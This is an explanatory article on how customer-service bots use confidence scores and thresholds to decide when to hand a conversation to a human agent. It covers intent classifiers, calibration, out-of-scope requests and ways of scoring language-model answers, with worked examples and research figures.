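# Confidence Thresholds and Human Hand-off in Automated Customer Service

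## What a confidence threshold does in a customer-service bot

Automated customer service uses software, called a bot, to handle requests that customers send by chat, email or telephone. The bot handles some requests alone and passes the rest to a human agent, an employee who takes over the conversation. This transfer is called a hand-off, or an escalation in much of the industry. Every company that runs such a bot needs a rule for when the bot should hand off a conversation.

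A common rule uses a confidence score, a number, usually from 0 to 1, that the system attaches to its output. The company picks a threshold, and the bot answers on its own only if the score is at or above it. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the score, because 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of anything, and two bots can attach their scores to quite different things.

### A bot that sorts messages into intents

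An intent is one of a fixed list of things a customer may want, such as "cancel order" or "dispute a charge". For each intent, the designers write sample phrases and a reply. When a message comes in, a classifier compares it with the phrases and gives each intent a score. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* describes the next step in Dialogflow, a platform for building bots. If the highest-scoring intent reaches the confidence threshold, Dialogflow returns it as the match. Otherwise, Dialogflow matches a catch-all called the fallback intent, or nothing if the designers haven't defined one.

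Suppose "I was charged twice" scores 0.82 for "dispute a charge" and 0.41 for "explain my bill". With a threshold of 0.6, the bot gives the prepared reply about disputed charges, but with a threshold of 0.9, it runs the fallback instead. The designers decide whether the fallback asks the customer to rephrase or transfers the conversation to a person. They can also keep the platform's default threshold, which is 0.3 in Dialogflow and 0.4 in Amazon's equivalent, Lex.

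The gap between scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. Lex returns the top five intents with their scores, and *Build more effective conversations on Amazon Lex with confidence scores*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses them in a sample banking bot. When a customer asks for a balance, the bot can act on the top intent if it scores 0.95 and the next scores 0.65. If they score 0.75 and 0.72, the bot asks whether the customer means the credit card or the checking account, unless the customer has only one of them. With only a threshold of 0.4, the bot would have accepted the 0.75 intent without asking.

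In this process, the confidence score applies only to how the bot sorts the customer's message. The reply was written beforehand, and the score does not measure whether that reply suits the customer.

### A bot that writes its own answer

In the newer design, a language model writes the reply. The system turns the customer's message into a search query, retrieves passages from the company's help pages, and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. Having a language model read the passages also improves the choice among them. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper on customer-service language models, found that the right help entry was ranked highest about 57% of the time when a ranking program chose alone, and about 81% of the time when a language model read the candidates first.

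A bot that drafts answers from documents can score each response after drafting it. Google Cloud's *Data store tool settings* describes a five-level scale, from "very low" to "very high", for confidence that the documents support everything in the response. The designers choose the lowest level they will accept, and the bot does not return a response below it. They can also instruct the model to output a fixed phrase when the documents do not contain the answer. Without using a score, that phrase triggers the same kind of no-match event as an unrecognised message.

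AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a filter that gives each response a grounding score, for whether it follows from the source, and a relevance score, for whether it addresses the question. Each score has its own threshold. If both are set at 0.7, the filter blocks a response that scores below 0.7 on either. In AWS's example, a bank's page lists a 23.99% charge for late credit-card payments. If a customer asks what a checking account costs and the bot quotes the late-payment charge, the answer is grounded but irrelevant. If a customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card and the bot answers 23.99%, the answer is relevant but ungrounded, because the page gives that figure for late payments. When a customer writes "I was charged twice", the bot sends its draft reply if the draft clears both thresholds. Otherwise, the filter substitutes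 a standard message, and the designers have to arrange any transfer to a person themselves.

Some bots can also act on the account. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* treats answering a question, looking inside an account and changing something in it as separate steps, each of which adds risk. A bot with account access could look up the two charges and refund one. Researchers test such bots with simulated customers. In *τ-bench* (2024), the bot has a written policy and tools that read and change a database, and the test evaluates both its messages and the final state of the database. A later version, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes a telephone company whose bot must transfer a customer under its policy if and only if the request falls outside what the bot can do. This rule doesn't use a score, but the bot still chooses whether to transfer at every step because, as *Act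 or Escalate?* (2026) points out, each tool call or reply is also a decision not to ask a person. A grounding score on the wording of a reply does not cover a refund the bot makes along with it.

### Four outcomes and the trade between them

Take the simplest arrangement, in which everything below the threshold goes to a person. Four things can then happen:

- The bot gives a right answer.
- The bot gives a wrong answer, and the customer with the double charge learns, falsely, that nothing is amiss.
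- The bot hands off a conversation in which its own answer would have been wrong. This is a needed hand-off.
- The bot hands off a conversation in which its own answer would have been right. This unneeded hand-off costs an employee's time and makes the customer wait.

The table follows 1,000 invented conversations. A bot that answered all of them would be right in 800 and wrong in 200.

| Threshold | Right answer given | Wrong answer given | Needed hand-off | Unneeded hand-off | Coverage | Error rate among answered |
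|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 760 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 88% | 13.6% |
| 0.7 | 640 | 50 | 150 | 160 | 69% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | 380 | 10 | 190 | 420 | 39% | 2.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 stops 70 wrong answers and adds 120 unneeded hand-offs, fewer than two for each wrong answer stopped. Raising it again to 0.9 stops only 40 more wrong answers and adds 260 unneeded hand-offs, or 6.5 for each. Voiceflow's *Adjusting the NLU Intent Confidence Threshold*, a help page from another bot-building platform, describes the same trade-off for intents, where a higher threshold reduces matches to unrelated intents but increases missed matches. The right threshold for a company depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a hand-off.

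Coverage is the share of conversations that the bot answers itself at a given threshold. The error rate among answered is the share of the bot's own answers that are wrong. With C right answers and E wrong ones in N conversations, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the formulas:

- coverage = (C + E) / N
- error rate among answered = E / (C + E)

At a threshold of 0.7, coverage is 690/1,000 and the error rate is 50/690. The two need to be read together because a bot can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nobody. If it hands off everything, the error rate is undefined because the second formula divides by zero. Researchers often plot the error rate against coverage as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) and other work in the field call this plot the risk-coverage curve.

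Other teams calculate precision and recall from the hand-offs. Precision is the share of hand-offs that were needed, and recall is the share of conversations needing a hand-off that got one. In the 0.7 row, precision is 150 out of 310, or 48%, and recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports more than 90% on both for a language-model agent that questions customers and routes their cases. To calculate such figures, someone has to judge which conversations needed a person. A company that only counts its transfers would see 310 in the 0.7 row but couldn't tell the 150 necessary ones from the 160 unnecessary ones, because nobody has graded the drafts that the bot withheld.

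In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) graded a 2-billion-parameter model's answers to 10,705 questions with known correct answers, nearly all from a reading-comprehension test. Their best confidence score came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal state. Answers scoring above a threshold of 0.53 made up 62% of the total and were 95% accurate. In the queue for human review, 43% of the answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so the threshold concentrated the errors where people would see them. The other 57% of the queue were correct answers that a person would have checked unnecessarily. These were test questions with a passage attached, not customer queries, so the proportions in a real service could differ a good deal.

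### Calibration and ranking ability

How favourable a trade the threshold can offer, and whether the company can predict it, depend on two separate properties of the score.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are right, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this a population-level property because it does not show which individual answers are wrong. Ranking ability is how well the scores place right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

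Two systems score the same 100 answers to billing questions, 80 of which are right. The first gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95. This ranks the answers perfectly, and a threshold of 0.97 would separate right from wrong. But the scores are badly calibrated, since none of the answers scored 0.95 is right. A manager who reads the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold at 0.9, expecting at most one wrong answer in ten, sends out all 20 wrong answers. The second system gives every answer 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, because any threshold lets through either all the answers or none.

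In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the gap between confidence score and observed accuracy averaged 0.07 when the model stated its own confidence and 0.22 when a trained classifier produced the score. But when 95% of the automatic answers had to be right, the classifier could automate 62% of the work, while the model's stated confidence could automate none. The stated confidence scores clustered near the model's overall accuracy, so they hardly distinguished one answer from another. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a milder version of this result among three models of different sizes, where the largest had higher calibration error but was still the best for deciding which cases to defer.

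For hand-off, ranking ability is a harder limit than calibration. Ranking ability determines which rows a table like the one above can contain, while good calibration lets the company predict which row a given threshold will produce. A company can correct poor calibration through recalibration, which means fitting a function that turns raw scores into better estimates of the chance of being right. If the function only stretches or squeezes the scale, the answers stay in the same order, so ranking ability does not change.

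In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimated how many right answers a threshold withholds when confidence scores don't reliably rank right answers above wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose scores have an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In a customer-service bot, each of those withheld answers would be an unneeded hand-off. The exact percentages would change with the distribution of the scores, but good calibration did not prevent the loss in this simulation.

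### Understood, correct or solved

Whether a score is calibrated also depends on what counts as "right", which might mean that the bot understood the request, that its answer is correct, or that the customer's problem is solved.

In the double charge example, the bot can understand the request without answering it correctly or solving the customer's problem. The intent bot may correctly file the message under "dispute a charge" and then reply that the second charge is only a pending authorisation, which will lapse in a few days. That is true for many customers, but this one has two completed payments, so the answer is wrong. Or the bot may correctly explain how to claim the money back, but the customer remains out of pocket because the claim form rejects their expired card.

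Losses at each step compound. If a bot understands 95 of 100 requests and answers 85% of those correctly, and 80% of the correct answers solve the problem, it gives about 81 correct answers and solves about 65 problems. A confidence score calibrated to understanding would average 0.95 for this bot, so a manager who read it as the rate of solved problems would overestimate that rate by about 30 percentage points.

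The platforms' scores measure different things. AWS's *nluIntentConfidence* defines the Lex score as confidence that the returned intent matches the user's intent, so it covers only whether the bot understood the request. The grounding checks come closer to measuring correctness, but they measure only how well the documents support a response. A fully supported response can still be wrong if the help page is out of date or does not apply to the customer's account.

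A company learns only after the conversation, if at all, whether the customer's problem was solved. Intercom, which sells a customer-service bot named Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that an answer helped, and also when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. It deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation. Its help page acknowledges that a customer who leaves in frustration and does not come back still counts as a resolution. A confidence score fitted to those records would estimate the chance that the customer stops asking for help, whether or not the problem was solved.

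## Scores from intent classifiers and why they mislead

An intent classifier gives every intent a raw number, called a logit, which is higher the better the intent fits the message. Logits have no fixed range, so most classifiers convert them to scores between 0 and 1 with a formula called softmax:

- score of an intent = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all intents

Suppose a bot has only three intents, and a customer writes "There's a fee on here I don't recognise".

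| Intent | Logit | exp(logit) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute a charge | 3 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| Explain my bill | 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| Cancel order | 1 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

The scores look like probabilities because they sum to 1, but the formula does not account for how often the classifier is right. Doubling all three logits keeps the intents in the same order but raises the top score from 0.67 to 0.87. The scores depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −1, −2 and −3 would also give a top score of 0.67, even though all three intents fit the message worse.

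Some systems also test the gap between the top two scores. AWS's sample banking bot uses this gap to decide when to ask a clarifying question. scikit-fallback, a software library for classifiers that may decline to answer, rejects a message if the top score is below one threshold or if its lead over the runner-up is below another. When scores sum to 1, as softmax scores do, the gap matters only at fairly low thresholds. In *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a thread on the forum of the bot-building platform Rasa, a user had set the threshold at 0.7 and the minimum gap at 0.1. With softmax scores, the gap setting could never reject a message that had passed the threshold, because a top score of 0.7 leaves at most 0.3 for all the other intents, making the gap at least 0.4. With a threshold of 0.4, the same setting would reject a message that scored 0.47 for one intent and 0.45 for another.

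The gap seems to be about as good as the top score as a general measure of confidence. *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence* (Cheng, Yang and Lin, 2026) compared the two on public test sets, with thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted requests below 5%. On BANKING77, which has 77 banking intents, the classifier accepted 86.7% of requests using the gap between logits and 86.6% using the top score. On HWU64, a set of requests to a conversational assistant, it accepted 77.9% using the gap and 78.3% using the top score.

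### The same number on different platforms

The thresholds in vendors' documentation range from 0.3 to 0.7 and do not all apply to the same kind of score. NICE CXone's *Set Up NLU and Action Fallback* and Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* both separate confidence in the intent from confidence in the bot's next action.

| Platform | What the score is for | Threshold | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
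| Dialogflow CX (Google Cloud) | Intent | 0.3 (default) | A no-match event occurs |
| Amazon Lex (AWS) | Intent | 0.4 (default) | Lex returns the fallback intent, a search intent or both, if the designers have configured them |
| NICE CXone | Next action | 0.4 (default) | The bot sends a fallback message |
| Rasa | Intent | 0.7 (example configuration) | A special fallback intent applies, and the example bot asks the customer to rephrase |
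| Rasa | Next action | 0.4 (default) | The bot apologises, asks the customer to rephrase and returns to the state before the message |

Setting the confidence threshold to 0 in Dialogflow CX restores the default of 0.3 instead of removing the threshold, according to Google Cloud's reference page.

A company can't reuse a threshold from one platform on another, since the platforms compute their scores differently. In AWS's example for *nluIntentConfidenceThreshold*, three intents score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. These sum to 1.80, so they can't be softmax scores over a single list of intents. Genesys, which sells contact-centre software, compared two engines for recognising intents. On the first, a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 removed wrong matches without removing many right ones. On the second, many wrong matches still passed at 0.2, and 0.6 was a reasonable setting. Genesys also warns that two bots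 on the same engine may need different thresholds.

Vendors' descriptions of the score can be confusing. When AWS (2020) announced confidence scores for Lex, it described them as the "likelihood" of an intent. On its reference page for the score field, AWS now calls the number relative, not absolute, and warns that improvements to Lex may change it. A threshold that worked last year could behave differently after an update, even if the company using Lex has changed nothing. In the Rasa thread, the user's messages often scored just under 0.7, and the reply called the choice of threshold "still an open research question" that took a lot of trial and error.

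### Training that keeps raising the scores

Training can also make classifiers overconfident. It usually minimises log loss, which for each example is −ln(score of the right intent). The loss is 0.105 if the right intent scores 0.90 and 0.010 if it scores 0.99, so training pushes the score higher even when the classifier already picks the right intent. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training reduces the loss further mainly by raising its scores.

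*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images still fell slightly, from 29% to 27%, but its log loss got worse and its scores became less trustworthy.

The researchers measured the mismatch with expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy after grouping predictions by score. On the same 100 categories, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network and 4.9 for a much older five-layer design. Larger networks and those with weaker regularisation, meaning fewer restraints on how closely a network fits its training data, tended to have larger gaps, though the researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

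The text results were milder. The gap was 6.6 to 8.0 points on three of the four tests. On the fourth, a set of Reuters news articles, it was only 0.85 points, and the classifier was wrong on just 3% of articles. None of the tests used customer messages, so a company cannot use these figures to estimate how overconfident its own bot is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still warns of overconfidence in the encoder models that many intent classifiers use, and recommends temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single fitted number.

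### Requests that fit no intent

Overconfidence from training affects requests that the bot was built for. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the bot's intents, can get high scores for a different reason. Softmax makes the scores of the known intents add up to 1, so one intent can score high just because the others fit even worse. One Rasa forum thread about this result is titled *Rasa classifies random input as intents with high probability*.

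Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test set, now known as CLINC150, for this problem. Paid crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests for 150 intents, in areas such as banking, travel and cooking. Another 1,200 requests were out of scope, including "how are my sports teams doing". These were hard to collect, because only about 69% of the requests that workers intended to be out of scope actually were.

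The researchers compared several ways of rejecting out-of-scope requests, including setting a threshold on the top score and training an extra "out of scope" intent on examples. Rodrigues and Vas (2026) later used the same data in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* to test newer systems, including Claude Haiku 4.5. This language model received only the list of intents and permission to answer "out of scope". Recall here is the share of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests that the system recognised as such.

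| System | Method of rejection | Accuracy on in-scope requests | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow (2019) | Threshold | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Rasa (2019) | Threshold | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| BERT (2019) | Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT (2019) | Extra intent, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| RoBERTa (2026) | Extra intent, 250 examples | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2026) | Instruction in the prompt | 89.2% | 85.6% |

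Larson and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, further on their set of intents and chose the confidence threshold that gave the best overall result on a validation set. BERT sorted known requests almost perfectly, but nearly half of the out-of-scope requests still scored above the threshold. Thresholds were also sensitive to the amount of training data. When the researchers halved the number of training phrases for each intent, the share of out-of-scope requests that Rasa caught fell from 31.2% to 1.0%.

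RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, did no better in 2026 than BERT had in 2019. Claude caught far more out-of-scope requests, but it also rejected more requests that the bot could have handled. The reported figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope test requests, against about 10 for RoBERTa. A service that hands off every rejected request would hand these off unnecessarily. Claude was also slower, taking a median of about a second per request, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

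A threshold set without out-of-scope requests can fail badly when they arrive. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold for CLINC150 using only in-scope requests and a 5% error target. It accepted 99.7% of in-scope test requests, of which 4.9% were misclassified. When a tenth of the requests were out of scope, the error rate rose to 14.1%, so the threshold must have accepted nearly all the out-of-scope requests.

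Researchers have tried to improve the score itself. *DROID* (2025) uses two representations of each message and a single threshold, and reports consistently strong results on three test sets, even when the classifier has been trained on only a quarter of the intents. Rasa also recommends adding an out-of-scope intent for requests that designers expect but do not support, though this helps most with the kinds of request they have anticipated.

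### Overlapping intents

Two intents can be so similar that the message alone does not show which one the customer means. In banking, as Cheng and colleagues point out, a customer who mentions a "card payment" may be asking about a declined payment or an unexpected fee. If the logits in the three-intent example were 3, 3 and 1, the top two intents would score 0.47 each. The top score is low even though the classifier has all but ruled out the third intent. A bot with a threshold of 0.4 would accept whichever of the two came first, while a bot with a threshold of 0.7 would reject the message and discard the information that only two intents were likely.

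A better model may not help if the list of intents is at fault. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 language models on 500 voice-assistant requests. For 21 of them, the most common error was mistaking a request to play music for a question about music. The models came from many developers, so the researchers suspected that the problem was the list of intents, in which the two overlap. A company that finds such a pair can merge the intents or have the bot ask which one the customer means.

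A classifier that compares whole sentences can miss clues in individual words. For example, it may predict a declined payment even though the word "fee" points to a question about charges. Cheng and colleagues added a second classifier that uses only words and short runs of letters, and lowered the confidence score when this classifier favoured a different intent. Compared with a score from the sentence classifier alone, coverage at the 5% target rose from 87.8% to 89.6% on BANKING77 and from 79.2% to 84.3% on HWU64.

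Some banking requests were still accepted on the combined score even though the two classifiers disagreed about them. Of these, 14.3% were misclassified, compared with 2.7% of all accepted requests. An acceptable overall error rate can therefore hide a group of requests that the bot gets wrong much more often.

### Changes in how customers write

Scores also depend on the kind of writing in the training phrases. Cheng and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in one word of each test request, as in "refnud", and left the threshold unchanged. On BANKING77, coverage fell from 89.6% to 74.0% because many misspelt requests received lower scores, but the error rate among accepted requests still rose from 2.7% to 6.0%. On CLINC150, the threshold gave almost no protection. Coverage fell only from 99.7% to 98.9%, while the error rate rose from 4.9% to 19.4%.

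Less visible changes may also matter. Before any threshold was applied, the CLINC150 classifier was wrong on 3.3% of the requests set aside for choosing a threshold and on 5.1% of the official test requests. Larson and colleagues had put all of each crowd worker's requests in the same part of the data, so the test requests came from different writers. That might explain the increase, although Cheng and colleagues caution that the gap alone does not prove that the two sets differ.

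Transcription errors are a further problem for telephone bots. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 written requests into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the recordings. At the highest noise level, the transcripts had a word error rate of about 29%, and the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier fell to 80.0%, from 92.5% on clean speech. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. A company that tests its threshold on typed messages would not see these errors.

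### The right intent with the wrong reply

An intent score does not cover the prepared reply, so it does not change when the reply goes out of date. Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, but nobody edits the reply for "return an item". A customer who asks "Can I send these shoes back?" gets the old deadline, and the intent still scores 0.98. A better classifier would not fix this. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes a feature that uses language models to match intents more accurately, but the feature does not change the bot's content. Cheng and colleagues' statistical guarantee for their threshold likewise covers errors in the intent, not whether the task that follows succeeds.

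A prepared reply can also be too general for the customer's situation. *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, a developer's post on AWS's support forum, describes a bot that answers requests to change an insurance policy with "Ok we will update policy". In the test message, an imagined customer whose husband had died the month before asked for his name to be removed. Lex gave the policy-change intent 0.78, above the default threshold of 0.4, but still triggered the fallback, and nobody on the forum explained why. If Lex had accepted the intent, it would have identified the request correctly, but the bot would have promised the change without acknowledging the death or asking for any documents the insurer might need.

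## Scores from language models and why they mislead

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of scoring a list of intents, so the company has to derive a confidence score from that process or add a check afterwards. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 ways of scoring an answer into three families, which use the probabilities of the tokens, the agreement among several answers, or the model's own stated confidence. A customer-service bot can also compare its reply with the company's documents, or pass it to a separate model trained to predict whether answers are right.

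Suppose a shoe shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks, "How long do I have to return these boots?" and the bot drafts, "You have 60 days." A useful score would be low for this draft.

### The probability of the words

Before writing each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. If the four words of the draft had probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.55 and 0.99, the product would be 0.51. Long replies get tiny products however good they are, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Here, that is the fourth root of the product, or 0.84.

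The model assigned a relatively low probability only to "60", the one word that matters, and the mean largely hides this. Adding six polite opening tokens with probabilities of 0.99 each would raise the score to 0.93 without making the reply more accurate.

This score needs no extra call and adds no delay, but the provider has to return the token probabilities. It measures how likely the model is to write these exact words after this exact text. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pinocchio* that this differs from confidence in the answer, since the same answer can be worded in many ways. "You have 30 days" may get a low probability only because "Returns are open for 30 days" was also likely.

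The probability a language model gives an answer depends heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took short factual answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the order of the answers changed as well as the scale. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A company that rewrites its bot's instructions may therefore need a new threshold, even if the bot's answers stay the same.

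### One token for "true" or for an option

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True). The system shows the model the question and the draft answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" gets 0.18, dividing 0.72 by their sum gives a score of 0.80. The model may also write the word in capitals or with a leading space, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the common variants.

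P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when prompted to judge whether its draft is correct. The judgement is a single token, so alternative wordings of the answer don't split the probability. It requires a second call to the model, though a short one. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared the scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The expected calibration error was 0.576 for the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens, 0.383 for the length-averaged version and 0.320 for P(True). Even the lowest of these errors is too large for the score to be treated as a probability.

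A model that wrongly gives the return period as 60 days will probably make the same mistake when it checks its answer. Kim and Kang found a related bias when they asked models to state their confidence in answers supplied to them. On questions a model had got wrong, it stated slightly more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, and about as much as in the correct one.

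When the bot only has to choose from a short list, the system can score the choice without a second call. It labels the options A, B and C and uses the probability of the chosen label as the score. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) used this method in an assistant for wholesale sales staff that decides whether to commit to a price, commit with conditions or hold. Over 1,512 simulated decisions, the option probabilities had a calibration error of 0.016, compared with 0.125 when the same model stated its confidence as a number. Their average error along the risk-coverage curve was also lower, at 0.092 against 0.152. Some of that second difference may come from better decisions, since the model chose correctly 79.5% of the time with option labels and 73.8% when it also had to state a confidence. The whole assistant ran on one desktop computer, and its automatic decisions took a median of 2.67 seconds.

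Option probabilities may be less informative if the model reasons in writing before it chooses. In the same assistant, a second model wrote out its reasoning on uncertain cases before choosing. Keeping errors on the commitment decision at or below 10% required a threshold of 0.739 for the first model and 0.997 for the second. After writing an argument for an option, a model may give that option nearly all the probability, although the two models also differed in other ways.

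### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any provider. The number is supposed to measure how likely the answer is to be right, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text.

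Stated confidence tends to bunch at high, round values. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. GLM-4-32B chose 5 for 81.4% of questions and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for 71.2%. DeepSeek's ratings were somewhat informative, averaging 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones. But a company setting a threshold on these scores would have to either accept all the answers DeepSeek rated 5 or hand them all off.

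The wording of an answer can affect a model's stated confidence more than whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang gave models correct reference answers and plausible wrong ones, and asked only for a probability. Average confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answers. In 46% of pairs, both answers received the same probability, and in 22% the wrong answer received a higher one. On one test set, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 0.114.

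Bots that carry out tasks can be overconfident for another reason. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), predicted confidence exceeded the observed success rate for all three methods tested. The paper suggests that a system that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. It recommends using such scores to rank cases, and recalibrating them before treating them as probabilities.

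If the provider returns token probabilities, a finer score is available. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model express its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, then averages over the digits it might have written:

- score = sum over digits d of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model gives the digit 9 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.87 instead of the 0.95 that the printed 9 alone would give. This breaks some of the ties. Further training on confidence raised the score's AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in training.

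### Agreement among repeated answers

The bot can also answer the same question several times with some randomness and count how often the answers agree. If it says "30 days" in seven of ten attempts, "60 days" in two and "14 days" in one, agreement on "30 days" is 0.7. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, introduced a version that weights each answer by its stated confidence.

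Semantic entropy takes account of how the other answers are spread. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, whatever their wording, and calculates

- semantic entropy = −sum of p × ln(p) over all groups,

where p is each group's share of the answers. The result is 0 if all ten agree and 0.80 for the split above. If the three dissenting answers all differed from one another, it would be 0.94, although the agreement on "30 days" would still be 0.7. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts the entropy to a confidence score that is 1 at zero entropy and falls smoothly as entropy rises.

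Agreement measures whether the model would give the same answer again. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the chance that a particular response is correct from the chance that the model can answer the question correctly in general. The two are easy to confuse here. If the bot's draft is one of the two "60 days" answers, an agreement score of 0.7 belongs to a different answer. The bot should either send the majority answer or give the draft the score of its own group, 0.2.

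*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes two examples that show when an agreement score works. Asked three times for the birthday of one of the researchers, a model gave three different dates, all wrong, and an agreement score would have caught the problem. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 every time. One of those numbers must have come up at least five times, so agreement would have been at least 0.5, although all ten answers were wrong. A shop's bot could repeat an outdated return period just as consistently.

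Agreement can also be low when the answers are correct. A model might answer "How can I pay?" with "by card" in one attempt and "by bank transfer" in the next, and both could be right.

According to Hayes and colleagues, semantic entropy takes five to ten times the normal computation. A company can run the attempts in parallel to limit the delay, but the system still has to wait for the slowest one and then group the answers. The researchers found that on hard reasoning questions, agreement scores from Llama-3.1-8B ranked answers little better than chance, and taking more samples did not help. The same methods worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, which are closer to a question about a return period.

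### Similarity to the documents and support from them

A bot that answers from help pages already has a similarity score for each passage it retrieves, so using the score takes no extra computation. The system represents the customer's message and each passage as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. The score measures only how closely the message and the passage resemble each other. A page on returning boots bought in a shop may score as highly as one on boots bought online, even if the two have different deadlines. Liu and Du first used embeddings to search for similar past decisions, but found that the embeddings matched the type of request and customer instead of the prices and margins that determined the decision. They switched to comparing those numbers directly.

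A support check, such as the grounding filters that cloud platforms offer, scores whether the draft follows from the retrieved passages. This usually takes one more API call. The check would catch "60 days" if the retrieved page listed 30, but would approve it if the search had found last year's page, which listed 60.

Finding the right passage also makes other confidence scores more reliable. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were very well calibrated when the retrieved documents included one that supported the answer, especially when confidence was measured by what the model stated or by agreement. When every document was irrelevant, calibration was worse, and accuracy fell noticeably even on questions the models could answer without documents. *NOVA* (2026) points out that the stated confidence of a bot that searches for documents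 has to account for uncertainty in the search. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), where the task was to assign the correct level of confidence to scientific claims, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro an online search raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%.

Some vendors have dropped the numerical threshold for this reason. My AskAI's *When Should AI Escalate to a Human?* (2026) says that the confidence score in a modern support bot is usually the model rating itself. The company's own bot hands off when it lacks the information to answer, and businesses that use it cannot set a threshold. The company reports that one retailer's resolution rate rose from 25% to 79% after the bot gained access to order, delivery and return data. My AskAI counts any conversation that did not go to a person as resolved, so the rise is in containment and not necessarily in solved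 problems. The bot must still judge whether its information is sufficient, and removing the score does not make a wrong judgement easier to detect.

### A separate model that predicts correctness

In the remaining approach, people or an automatic grader mark a large set of answers as right or wrong, and a second model learns to predict the mark. Its score therefore estimates the probability that the graders would count an answer as correct. At run time, the system needs one pass through the second model, which can be small.

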